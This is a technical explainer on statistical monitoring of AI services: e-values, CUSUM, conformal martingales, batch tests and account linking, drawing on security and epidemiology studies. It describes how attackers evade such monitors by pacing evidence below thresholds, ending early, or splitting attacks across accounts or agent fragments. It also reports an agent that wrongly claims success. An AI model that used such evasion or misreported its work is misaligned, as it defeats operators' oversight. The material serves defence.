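E-values let an operator combine detectors without estimating how the detectors depend on each other. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) gives the usual definition: an e-value is a non-negative quantity whose mean is at most 1 when nothing is wrong. An e-value therefore reaches 100 on at most 1% of harmless requests, since otherwise its mean would exceed 1. One formula that turns a p-value into an e-value is 1/(2√p), which has a mean of exactly 1 when p is uniform.

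The average of several e-values is also an e-value, however strongly the detectors depend on each other, because the mean of an average is the average of the means. Fisher's method is vulnerable to dependence, because correlation leaves the mean of its statistic unchanged but makes extreme totals more common.

This protection greatly reduces sensitivity on single requests. The example request for Fisher's method had p-values of 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15. Their e-values average 1.8, far below the 100 needed for an alarm at the 1% level, whereas only one harmless request in 210 would reach its Fisher total if the detectors were independent. With 1,000 calibration examples, this formula can't give an e-value above 16, so it could never raise an alarm at that level on one request.

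E-values are more useful over time. In the running example, each detector's likelihood ratio, e^(s − 0.5) for a score s, is an e-value. The operator can average the five ratios for each request and feed the logarithm of the average into a CUSUM with a threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The earlier proof still applies, so the run length is at least a million requests however the detectors depend on one another. Statisticians call processes with this kind of guarantee e-detectors. This one detects the example's attack in about 17 requests if the detectors are independent and about 28 if they are copies. Adding the log-likelihood ratios instead takes about six requests with independent detectors, but the run-length guarantee fails when the detectors are correlated.

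Averaging e-values doesn't solve the problem of unusual accounts or drift. The mean has to be at most 1 given everything that happened before, and an account that always scores high violates this after a few requests. Wang points out that these methods also depend on a correct description of healthy behaviour.

### Conformal martingales

A conformal martingale needs no fixed calibration set. The software ranks each new observation among all earlier ones in the same stream, breaking ties at random. If the observations are exchangeable, the resulting p-values are uniform and independent, whatever the distribution of the scores. The software converts the p-values to e-values and multiplies these together.

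Like any product without resets, this product can shrink during a long harmless history. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* proves that the standard method's delay can grow in proportion to the length of that history. Even in standard versions that restart, the delay can grow with the square root of the required run length. The paper's method restarts the evidence at every possible starting point and chooses its e-values more carefully, so its delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. For a run length of a million, the square root is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2, one version of the new method detected the latest change tested about 350 times as fast as the standard method.

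The theory assumes that observations are independent, with one distribution before the change and another after it. A harmless change in the service's users therefore counts as a change to detect, so the operator still has to find out whether an attack caused the alarm.

### Why no rule can promise both

A rule cannot have both a finite average run length and a 95% chance of never raising a false alarm. If it has a 95% chance of never raising an alarm on harmless traffic, its waiting time is infinite in 95% of cases, so the average is infinite too. A rule with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

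*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) extends this argument to many streams, such as the accounts on a service. It also notes that the worst-case detection delay has no upper limit under the lifetime guarantee. The rule has to spread a 5% chance of error over an endless future, so it needs more evidence the later an attack begins.

The number of requests needed to raise an alarm can grow slowly as the attack starts later. Suppose the rule gives the k-th possible starting point a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of the 5%. These fractions add up to 1, so the shares total 5%. With the running example's five independent detectors, an attack that begins at request 1,000 then needs about 7 requests to raise an alarm, and one that begins at request 1,000,000 needs about 12.

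As a compromise, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to the expected monitoring time, which they call error over patience. The longer a rule is expected to run, the larger its chance of error may be. The conflict also disappears when monitoring has a fixed end, so an operator can limit the chance of a false alarm per session.

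## Attacks that leave too little evidence to accumulate

A fused CUSUM can miss an attack even when every p-value is exact. Its running total for an entity rises only when that entity's requests are suspicious enough to exceed the allowance, and it usually takes several such requests to reach the threshold. An attack that is very weak, very short or spread over many accounts may never push any total that high.

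### Evidence below the allowance

If an attack raises all five scores in the running example by 0.5 instead of 1, the Fisher statistic averages 15.3 per request, well above the harmless average of 10 but below the allowance of 16. The total therefore tends to fall by 0.7 per request, and only a run of unusually high scores triggers an alarm. With h = 43, the alarm takes roughly 150 requests on average, compared with 7.7 for the full-strength attack.

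The scores contain enough evidence for a much faster alarm. The mean log-likelihood ratio of this weak attack is 5 × 0.5²/2 = 0.625 per request, so Lorden's estimate gives a delay of about 22 requests for a run length of a million. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applies the same kind of formula to weekly traffic tests and concludes that attackers who act more like ordinary users take longer to detect but don't become undetectable. In the running example, even a rule designed to detect a rise of only 0.1 in every score would need about 550 requests. If the attack's scores have exactly the harmless distribution, no rule that uses only those scores can detect it.

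An operator can cover a range of attack strengths by running CUSUMs with different allowances in parallel. With b = 12, the weak attack raises the total by 3.3 per request. If the operator runs this CUSUM beside the one with b = 16, giving each a run length of two million requests keeps their combined false alarms to at most one per million. This raises the threshold from 88 to 92 for b = 12 and from 43 to 45 for b = 16. The pair then detects the weak attack in about 29 requests and the full-strength attack in about 8. With the original thresholds, the limit on false alarms would double to two per million.

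### A bound on hidden damage

An attacker who knows the allowance can deliberately stay below it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates how much damage this allows in an industrial process whose controller uses the same chi-squared statistic as Tunga and colleagues. The attacker can change every reading and knows everything the controller knows. The paper measures damage by how far the attack moves the controller's estimate of the process from the truth.

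A chi-squared detector raises an alarm when one measurement's statistic exceeds a threshold a. The attacker can therefore hold the statistic at a indefinitely. The statistic is a squared distance, so each false reading shifts the estimate by at most c√a, where c depends on the process. In a stable process, at most a fraction r of the accumulated shift remains after each step, with r below 1. The shifts add up to at most c√a × (1 + r + r² + ...), so the long-run error is at most

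c√a / (1 − r)

Under a CUSUM, the attacker can hold the statistic no higher than the allowance b, so √b replaces √a in the bound. The chi-squared detector's bound is therefore √(a/b) times as large as the CUSUM's. In a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, a was 9.83 and b was 6, so the ratio was 1.28. Murguia and Ruths also state that the chi-squared bound is at least twice as large for two sensors and false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but their formula gives ratios between 1.5 and 2.1.

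An engineer can compare such a bound with the error the plant can safely tolerate, without guessing what the attack will look like. If the bound is too high, the engineer can lower the allowance and accept slower detection or more false alarms. The bound holds only for stable processes. In an unstable process, the error can grow without limit while neither detector raises an alarm.

A similar argument limits the evidence an attacker can leave in the running example. If an entity sends n requests without an alarm, the requests' Fisher statistics must sum to less than 16n + 43. This doesn't limit the harm, because the harm from a dangerous answer doesn't fade as an error in a stable process does. A second CUSUM, with b = 12 and h = 92, makes the limit on evidence stricter. It raises an alarm within 24 requests if an attacker holds every Fisher statistic at 16.

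### Attacks that end early

The long-run bound also does not cover the start of an attack. In the reactor, the CUSUM's threshold was 4.1, so an attacker who started from a total of zero could push the first statistic to 10.1 without an alarm, slightly more than the 9.83 that the chi-squared detector allows. The effect of that first push fades, but it may be enough for a brief attack.

If the running example's attacker sends only three requests, the fused CUSUM raises an alarm about 4% of the time. No other rule could do very well at such a low false-alarm rate. The three requests produce 15 scores, and the best test adds them up. When limited to one false alarm per million harmless groups of three requests, this test catches 19% of these attacks. With a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch 94%, but the service would have about 330 false alarms a day if all traffic came in groups of three.

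Using a high single-request threshold alongside the CUSUM helps catch brief attacks that are conspicuous. The earlier pairing of any-fires with the fused CUSUM raised both thresholds to keep false alarms at one per million requests. Adding any-fires without changing the CUSUM's threshold would double the permitted false alarms. But any-fires catches fewer than one in 2,500 attacks that consist of three weak requests.

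### Evidence divided among accounts

An attacker with many accounts can make a long attack look like many short ones, which has the same effect as splitting it among sessions. Khilar cites a 2026 Anthropic report of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to collect answers from the company's model and train another model on them. If ten accounts each send three of the running example's attack requests, at least one account sets off its fused CUSUM only about a third of the time.

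The pieces may also be harmless by themselves and become dangerous only in combination. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, study attacks that divide a harmful program among the messages of several AI agents. They prove a limit for monitors that check each fragment separately and raise an alarm if any check fires. For K fragments,

detection probability ≤ (α₁ + ... + α_K) + (TV₁ + ... + TV_K)

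Here αᵢ is the false-alarm rate of the check on fragment i, and TVᵢ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any yes-or-no test's firing rates on malicious and harmless fragments. The check on fragment i therefore fires on a malicious fragment with probability at most αᵢ + TVᵢ. By the union bound, adding these probabilities gives the result.

With ten fragments, a 1% false-alarm rate per check, and each TVᵢ equal to 0.005, the monitor catches at most 15% of attacks. If the checks are independent, it also flags 9.6% of harmless sets of ten. Looser thresholds would catch more attacks, but mainly because they would flag more of everything, including harmless sets. The bound is uninformative when fragments differ clearly from harmless ones, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1.

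The bound doesn't cover monitors that score the fragments jointly. Suppose each of two fragments contains one of two equally common phrases. The choices are independent in harmless traffic, but in an attack both fragments contain the same phrase. Each fragment alone is indistinguishable from a harmless one, so its TVᵢ is zero. A joint monitor can still gain evidence by checking whether the phrases match, since they do in every attack but in only half of harmless pairs. A CUSUM that adds separate scores would miss this relationship because it never compares the fragments.

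Hu and Wang's experiments show that a monitor can have access to all the fragments and still miss the attack. In one test, a monitor that read all the fragments together blocked none of 50 attacks. A second monitor, which was given the type of encoding the attacker had used, blocked all 50, but a real defender would rarely have this information. In another test, a joint monitor trained only on harmless traffic had an AUC of 0.874. It detected 25% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and only 6% at a 1% rate.

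### SwarmReconGuard

*SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) tested whether a service can detect a divided attack by pooling evidence from all its users. They simulated a public web service with 10 to 10,000 identities, each sending three requests. In the attacks, the identities together mapped what information the service would reveal. The detectors scored successive windows of up to 64 requests across the whole service.

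The researchers trained the detectors on two attack policies, then tested them on 80 runs with those policies, 200 with five unseen policies and 160 with harmless traffic.

| Method | Known policies caught | Unseen policies caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood ratio, each window alone | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| CUSUM | 75.0% | 20.5% | 1.25% |
| Hybrid CUSUM | 48.75% | 21.5% | 0.625% |

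The likelihood ratio compares each window with normal distributions fitted to harmless traffic and to the two known attacks. It detected those two attacks perfectly but caught only 6 of the 200 unseen attacks, compared with 41 for CUSUM.

The false-alarm rates aren't matched, although the difference is only two harmless runs. More importantly, the likelihood ratio had a higher AUC than CUSUM on unseen attacks (0.748 against 0.703), so CUSUM's advantage depends on where the thresholds were set. The two methods also use different scores, because CUSUM accumulates a version of the likelihood ratio that adjusts for traffic volume. Without accumulation, that version caught 21.1% of all attacks and flagged 0.625% of harmless runs, while CUSUM caught 36.1% and flagged 1.25%. Their AUCs were almost equal, so part of this gain may also come from the threshold.

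The hybrid CUSUM accumulates an average of three scores. It caught 31.4% of attacks with 1,000 identities and 85.7% with 10,000, but was ineffective with 100 or fewer. Larger populations sent more requests, so there was more evidence to accumulate, although the ordinary CUSUM did not improve steadily with size. All the traffic came from scripts on one artificial service. The experiment also marked where each run began and ended, which a real service would have to work out itself.

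### Testing batches of traffic

The operator can also collect requests into batches and test whether each batch differs from harmless traffic. However, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* notes that harmless requests heavily dilute the attack. In the running example, one attack request raises a batch's summed Fisher statistic by 12.3 on average, and the random variation in that sum grows with the square root of the batch size. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a batch of 1,000 requests therefore needs about 27 attack requests to reach the threshold on average, and a batch of 100,000 needs about 270. Testing smaller batches detects smaller attacks but raises one false alarm a day instead of one every 100 days.

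Khilar measured false alarms on real conversations with a chatbot. He added 50 simulated attack accounts to each week's traffic and set every test to a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the results for an attack that collected answers to generated mathematics problems.

| Test | Attacks caught | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most unusual group of accounts | 93% | 0.7% |
| Average shift in the week's traffic | 71% | 4.1% |
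| Maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples | 60% | 11.6% |

Tests that examined each account separately caught at most 1% of attacks. The actual false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 24 weeks of data. On 17 later weeks, improved versions of the group test caught between 86% and 100% of similar attacks with about 2% false alarms, but attackers made up at least 14% of the accounts in these tests. When attackers made up 2.5% or less, no test caught a useful share of attacks while staying within its intended false-alarm rate.

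Harmless groups can also act together. When 3 or 10 accounts ran a standard mathematics benchmark, they set off the group test in 79–80% of weeks. Khilar proves that if a harmless group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a fraction π of weeks, a test with false-alarm rate α can catch the attack in at most α/π of weeks. With a 1% false-alarm rate and such a group in one week out of ten, the limit is 10%.

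### Linking related accounts

A batch alarm can be a starting point for finding the other attacking accounts. When Khilar's original group test fired, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the attack, but it flagged only 12–31% of the attacking accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) uses the timing of requests to look for the rest. If a few programs share many accounts, activity on one account tends to start soon after activity on another ends, a pattern not seen among unrelated users.

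One test of the method used three hours of real traffic, with between 1,611 and 3,069 active accounts, plus simulated groups. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes for four types of group. Even with a high AUC, many of the links can be wrong. In a smaller test with simulated users, the AUC for one 40-account group was 0.97, but 28% of the 40 highest-ranked accounts were unrelated to the group. For some other types of group, most of the highest-ranked accounts were unrelated. Accounts that operate independently leave no timing pattern for the method to find.

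False alarms are a greater problem without a starting point, because a company that spreads its work over several accounts looks the same as an attacker. If harmless groups are as common as attacking ones, half of all alarms are genuine, but if harmless groups are 100 times as common, only about 1% are. Each of the three hours of real traffic contained one group of 12 to 56 accounts that appeared to share work in this way. Khilar could not tell whether these groups were harmless.

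Once the operator has linked a group of accounts, a single fused CUSUM can accumulate evidence from all of them. Merging harmless accounts doesn't change the guaranteed limit on false alarms per request, but each false alarm then affects every account in the group. The guarantee fails if the operator links accounts because their scores were high and then counts those same scores in the merged total. Starting the total at zero and adding only scores from later requests avoids this error, but gives the attacker more time.

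## What tests of accumulated scores have found

The large gains in the running example were calculated, not measured in tests. Researchers have tested related methods on security alerts, AI agents and disease outbreaks, mostly with simpler arithmetic than a fused CUSUM.

### Risk-based alerting

Many security operations centres combine alerts using risk-based alerting, which the log-analysis company Splunk has popularised since 2018. Each alert adds to the risk score of the user or machine it concerns. Analysts receive a case only when that score passes a limit or when, say, three different rules have fired on one machine within a day. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be harmless, but all three on one machine in a day could mean malware is stealing data.

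One company that adopted the method reported 80% fewer alerts, and another reported that its false-positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. These figures don't show whether the companies also missed more attacks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on eight sets of alerts in which the alerts caused by an attack were known. One set came from a company's production network, where 44 servers produced 15,060 alerts in just under six days. The researchers simulated an attack there, which caused 1,866 of the alerts. The other seven came from test networks with scripted users.

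Their version scores each alert, whereas Splunk's totals the risk for each machine. Analysts read from the highest score down until they run out of time. The score is a weighted average of five features: the rule's severity level, the number of alerts on the same machine around the same time, the number of different rules that produced those alerts, the rarity of the alert type and the irregularity of its timing. The researchers set the weights for each dataset using the other seven.

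The study compared this score with sorting by severity alone. On the two datasets with the lowest share of attack alerts, an analyst who read the top 10% of alerts by combined score would have seen 43 of 44 attack alerts in the first and 50 of 51 in the second. Sorting by severity would have shown 28.6 and 7.7 on average. Even so, about 19 in 20 of the top alerts in the first dataset were false. The study also counted missed alerts rather than missed attacks, and an analyst who overlooks one of an attack's fifty alerts can still detect the attack from the others.

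The score uses alerts from both before and after the one it rates, which is a more serious limitation for live monitoring. With a one-hour window, an alert can't be ranked until 30 minutes after it occurs. Uetz and colleagues also tested a version that uses only earlier alerts. The table averages their AUCs separately for the four recordings that lasted nearly four days or longer and the four that lasted under two hours.

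| Ranking method | All eight datasets | Four long recordings | Four short recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity alone | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Combined score, earlier and later alerts | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Combined score, earlier alerts only | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Without later alerts, the combined score is barely better than severity on average. It is still clearly better on the long recordings, including a nearly perfect ranking on the production network, but worse on the short ones. A recording of 11 or 19 minutes contains little history to accumulate, so the long recordings are probably the better guide to a service that runs all year.

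Counting different rules also worked better than counting alerts. Used alone, the best version of the rule count had a mean AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for the best version of the alert count. One misconfigured program can set off the same rule hundreds of times, while an attack with several steps tends to set off several rules. A CUSUM on Fisher's statistic doesn't distinguish repeated responses from one detector from responses by several detectors across requests, because a detector adds to the total each time it responds to the same harmless habit. A reviewer could see what had happened from the separate record for each detector, but only after the alarm.

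### Sums, maxima and rarity weights

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, compared several ways of adding up an entity's alerts on the same underlying signals. The experiment used simulated logs of a large technology company with 200 employees and about 415,000 events a day. The logs included 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Each of the ten runs covered 36 hours, with the first 12 reserved for learning normal behaviour.

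Most of the methods use a noisy-OR. If an entity's signals have weights w₁, w₂ and so on between 0 and 1, its risk is

r = 1 − (1 − w₁) × (1 − w₂) × ...

Two signals of weight 0.5 therefore give a risk of 0.75. The risk halves every six hours if nothing new happens. An alarm requires both a risk of 0.7 and either two signals that support each other or one signal with a weight of at least 0.5.

The table shows how each method performed with its default settings, and then how many attacks its highest-ranked alarms caught with at most ten false alarms a day.

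| Method | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Attacks caught within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single signal | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Noisy-OR, support must come from different detectors | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Noisy-OR with strong rarity weights | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Accumulation alone did not help. The plain sum caught fewer attacks at ten false alarms a day than taking the largest single signal, a form of the any-fires rule, did at fewer than one. The comparison favours the sum, because the largest-signal method might have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

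Most of the improvement came from the rarity weights, which reduce a signal's score s according to f, the number of times its rule fires per day. The ordinary noisy-OR uses s/(1 + ln(1 + f)), and the last method in the table uses s/(1 + f/10), which reduces the scores of very frequent rules more. A rule with a score of 0.8 that fires 1,000 times a day has a weight of 0.10 under the first formula, so 12 firings on one entity in quick succession bring the risk to 0.7. Under the second formula its weight is 0.008, and reaching the same risk takes 152 firings. A rule with the same score that fires once a day has a weight of 0.73 under the second formula.

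This result is relevant to Fisher's method because a noisy-OR also adds logarithms. Ignoring the decay over time, −ln(1 − r) is the sum of −ln(1 − w) over the signals. If every 1 − w were a p-value, a noisy-OR would rank entities exactly as Fisher's method does. P-values also include the rarity adjustment. A score that one in ten harmless requests reaches adds 4.6 to Fisher's statistic, and a score that one in a thousand reaches adds 13.8. Canale's results therefore support converting scores to p-values before combining them, although no method in the experiment used p-values.

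Uetz and colleagues seem to contradict this, since ranking rare alert types first did no better than chance in their study. On one dataset the AUC was at most 0.07, so the ranking put most attack alerts below the harmless ones. The attack produced a third of that dataset's alerts, and the rarity count included them, so repeated attack alerts looked common. Measuring rarity against a calibration set of harmless requests avoids this, provided attackers can't add their own requests to it.

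Canale also trained two methods, naive Bayes and stacking, on labelled attacks and tested them on seven further runs. At ten false alarms a day, rarity weighting caught 45% of attacks in these runs. Naive Bayes, which adds up log-likelihood ratios as if the signals were independent, caught only 37%, perhaps because the signals overlap. Stacking, in which a model learns how to combine the signals, caught 59%, and did just as well when its training data left out ten of the attack types. Stacking looks promising, but the same simulator produced its training and test data, and few AI services have as many labelled attacks.

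A fair comparison with separate alerts also has to account for how operators tune their rules. Separate alerts from untuned rules caught no attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day. With exceptions for the entities that regularly set off each rule, separate alerts caught 52%, and rarity-weighted fusion of the same tuned rules with behavioural signals caught 63%. That 11-point gain is a more realistic estimate of the benefit of fusion than the gap between 49% and zero.

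### Faint anomalies and old evidence

Another of Canale's experiments tests accumulation on the attacks it should suit best. Each run included ten bundles, each with three faint anomalies on the same person or service within a few hours. For a person, a bundle might consist of access outside working hours, a new device and an unusually large amount of data read.

Rarity-weighted fusion detected 70% of the bundles with about 30 false alarms a day, compared with 25% for fixed signatures. Separate alerts from the behavioural detectors, which flag anything new for a given entity, caught 87% of the bundles but raised hundreds of false alarms a day. The signals were therefore visible one by one, though hard to find among the false alarms, and Canale's conclusion that they are invisible individually is too strong. With at most ten false alarms a day, fusion caught 37% of all attacks in these runs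 and signatures caught none. The paper doesn't give the share of bundles caught at that limit.

Lengthening the risk's half-life from 1 hour to 24 hours raised false alarms from 9.7 to 120 a day and lowered the share of attacks caught within a limit of ten false alarms a day from 56% to 33%. These figures come from three runs.

A small calculation shows why. If harmless signals of weight 0.05 reach an entity at random, once an hour on average, its average risk is 0.07 with a half-life of 1 hour. A half-life of 24 hours raises the average to 0.63, close to the alarm threshold of 0.7, without any suspicious activity. Busy entities have the highest risk, so no single threshold suits all entities.

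Because a CUSUM subtracts an allowance, a busy harmless account's activity lowers its total at least as fast as it raises it. The half-life result therefore applies to totals that only fade with time, and it doesn't show that a CUSUM should discard old evidence within hours. It does suggest that an operator who replaces the allowance with a simple decay will have trouble detecting slow attacks.

All these results come from a simulator in which every log can be linked to the right person or machine. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which come from a single source, rarity-weighted fusion found none of 169 known intrusion events and raised three false alarms a day.

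### When more signals don't help

The evidence for fusion was weaker in CURA, the monitor for computer-use agents described earlier. Its eight signals together did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones significantly better than the agent's token count alone, and adding six more signals made the combination significantly worse. In a stricter analysis, Kumar and colleagues chose the signals and fitted every component again without the test runs, and the eight-signal combination's AUC fell from 0.828 to 0.802, the same as the token count's.

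The result was worse on a second agent, an open model with 7 billion parameters that solved 113 of the same 361 tasks. Token count alone had an AUC of 0.818, compared with 0.768 for the eight signals together. This agent tended to fail by repeating itself, whereas the stronger one tended to work for a long time and then wrongly report success. A combination fitted to one kind of failure may therefore not work well for another.

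These AUCs are for complete runs, and they depend on weights fitted to few examples (71 failures for the stronger agent). Fisher's method has no weights to overfit, though signals that carry no information still dilute its combined score.

The earlier comparison of live alarms used held-out results only for the six-signal CUSUM. Measured on the same footing, with similar false-alarm rates, it and a CUSUM on token count alone caught these numbers of the 71 failures:

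| Limit on false alarms per successful run | Six signals, CUSUM | Token count, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 19 |
| 10% | 30 | 24 |
| 20% | 43 | 27 |

Fusion improved live alarms more than judgements about complete runs, but it hardly helped at the strictest limit. The 10% alarm also worked mainly on failures that took time to develop. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, 22% on browser tasks, and none of the five on document and media-player tasks, because most of the missed runs ended quickly and without obvious trouble. The false-alarm rate tripled when the researchers gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold.

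### Many streams about one outbreak

Public-health agencies also track several noisy signals, such as case counts, doctor visits, web searches and symptom surveys. All of these rise during an outbreak, but a separate alarm on each would produce many false alarms. *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2025) combined twelve such streams for COVID-19 in the United States. Its method estimates how fast each stream has grown over a recent window, such as three weeks, converts the growth into a p-value, and merges the p-values with Stouffer's method. It therefore accumulates evidence within each stream before fusing across streams.

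They tested it on 488 upswings in 152 hospital regions between January 2021 and June 2022. The false-positive rate was 5% for every method. They sorted the streams into three groups by how well each one detected upswings alone, then compared each group's combined test with the group's best single stream and with a method by Stolerman and colleagues. That method is a k-of-n vote, which gives each stream a yes or no according to its growth and raises an alarm when there are enough yeses.

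| Streams combined | Average gain in detection over the best single stream | Average gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 2% | 7% |
| Five medium | 21% | 30% |
| Four weak | 50% | 70% |

The gain was largest where the individual streams were weakest, as the running example suggests. The result for the strong group is the least informative, because Lyu and colleagues used the same three streams to decide, in hindsight, when an upswing had begun.

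The comparison with voting supports keeping the full p-values but overstates their benefit, because the two methods also estimate growth differently. With windows shorter than two weeks, the best single stream under the new method could detect more upswings than the vote over a whole group, so some of the improvement must come from better estimates for each stream.

Including weak streams did little harm here. The best possible combination used ten of the twelve streams, and using all twelve reduced detection by at most 5%. Combining the medium streams also made the detection of upswings far more consistent across the country. Doctor visits alone, for example, were a poor signal in much of the West Coast, Northeast and Midwest, possibly because patients there had switched to remote appointments.

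An outbreak is a favourable case for Stouffer's method because it eventually raises most of the streams, such as case counts and web searches. An attacker, unlike a virus, may be able to keep several detectors' scores low.

### Evidence from related entities

The outbreak study and Canale's simulation also tested whether evidence from one entity should count towards another. Lyu and colleagues averaged each region's growth rate with those of the three regions whose past epidemics had been most similar, which often raised detection by 10–20%. Averaging over networks based on travel, commuting or distance reduced detection, because neighbouring regions in those networks were often at a different stage of the epidemic or had a different pattern.

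In Canale's version, a signal about one entity adds 40% of its weight to the entities linked with it, such as a person's laptop or the service they logged in to. Entities with more than 150 links don't pass anything on. With at most ten false alarms a day, passing on weight raised the share of attacks caught from 62% to 81% when the attack left traces in several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% when it was confined to one layer.

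The links increased the number of separate cases analysts had to open for each detected attack from 2.2 to 4.3, because every entity the attack touched could raise its own alarm. But removing the list that links devices to owners increased false alarms by 64%, because a person's account and laptop became two entities that could each raise an alarm over the same harmless behaviour.

### What the comparisons hold equal

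The four studies differ in what they accumulate and in how they match false alarms, so their gains can't be ranked against one another.

| Study | How it combines signals | How it accumulates them | What it holds equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uetz and colleagues | Weighted average | Alerts within a window | Share of alerts read, averaged over all possible shares |
| Canale | Noisy-OR | Risk that halves every six hours | Ten false alarms a day |
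| Kumar and colleagues | Sum of standardised signals | CUSUM | Share of successful runs that raise an alarm |
| Lyu and colleagues | Stouffer's method | Growth within a window | 5% false-positive rate |

Only Kumar and colleagues test a CUSUM, and their evidence that fusing its input helps consists of differences of 1, 6 and 16 failed runs. Lyu and colleagues are the only ones to combine p-values, and they use Stouffer's method instead of Fisher's. Canale's comparison is relevant to Fisher's method because of the rarity weights, while the study of risk-based alerting supports only the general idea that alerts are easier to interpret alongside nearby ones.

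The false-alarm limits in these studies are also far looser than the one in the running example. Canale's limit of ten a day is one per 41,500 logged events, while the fused CUSUM's is one per million requests. A 5% false-positive rate is even looser. None of the studies tests an attacker who knows how the score accumulates and paces the attack to stay below the threshold.
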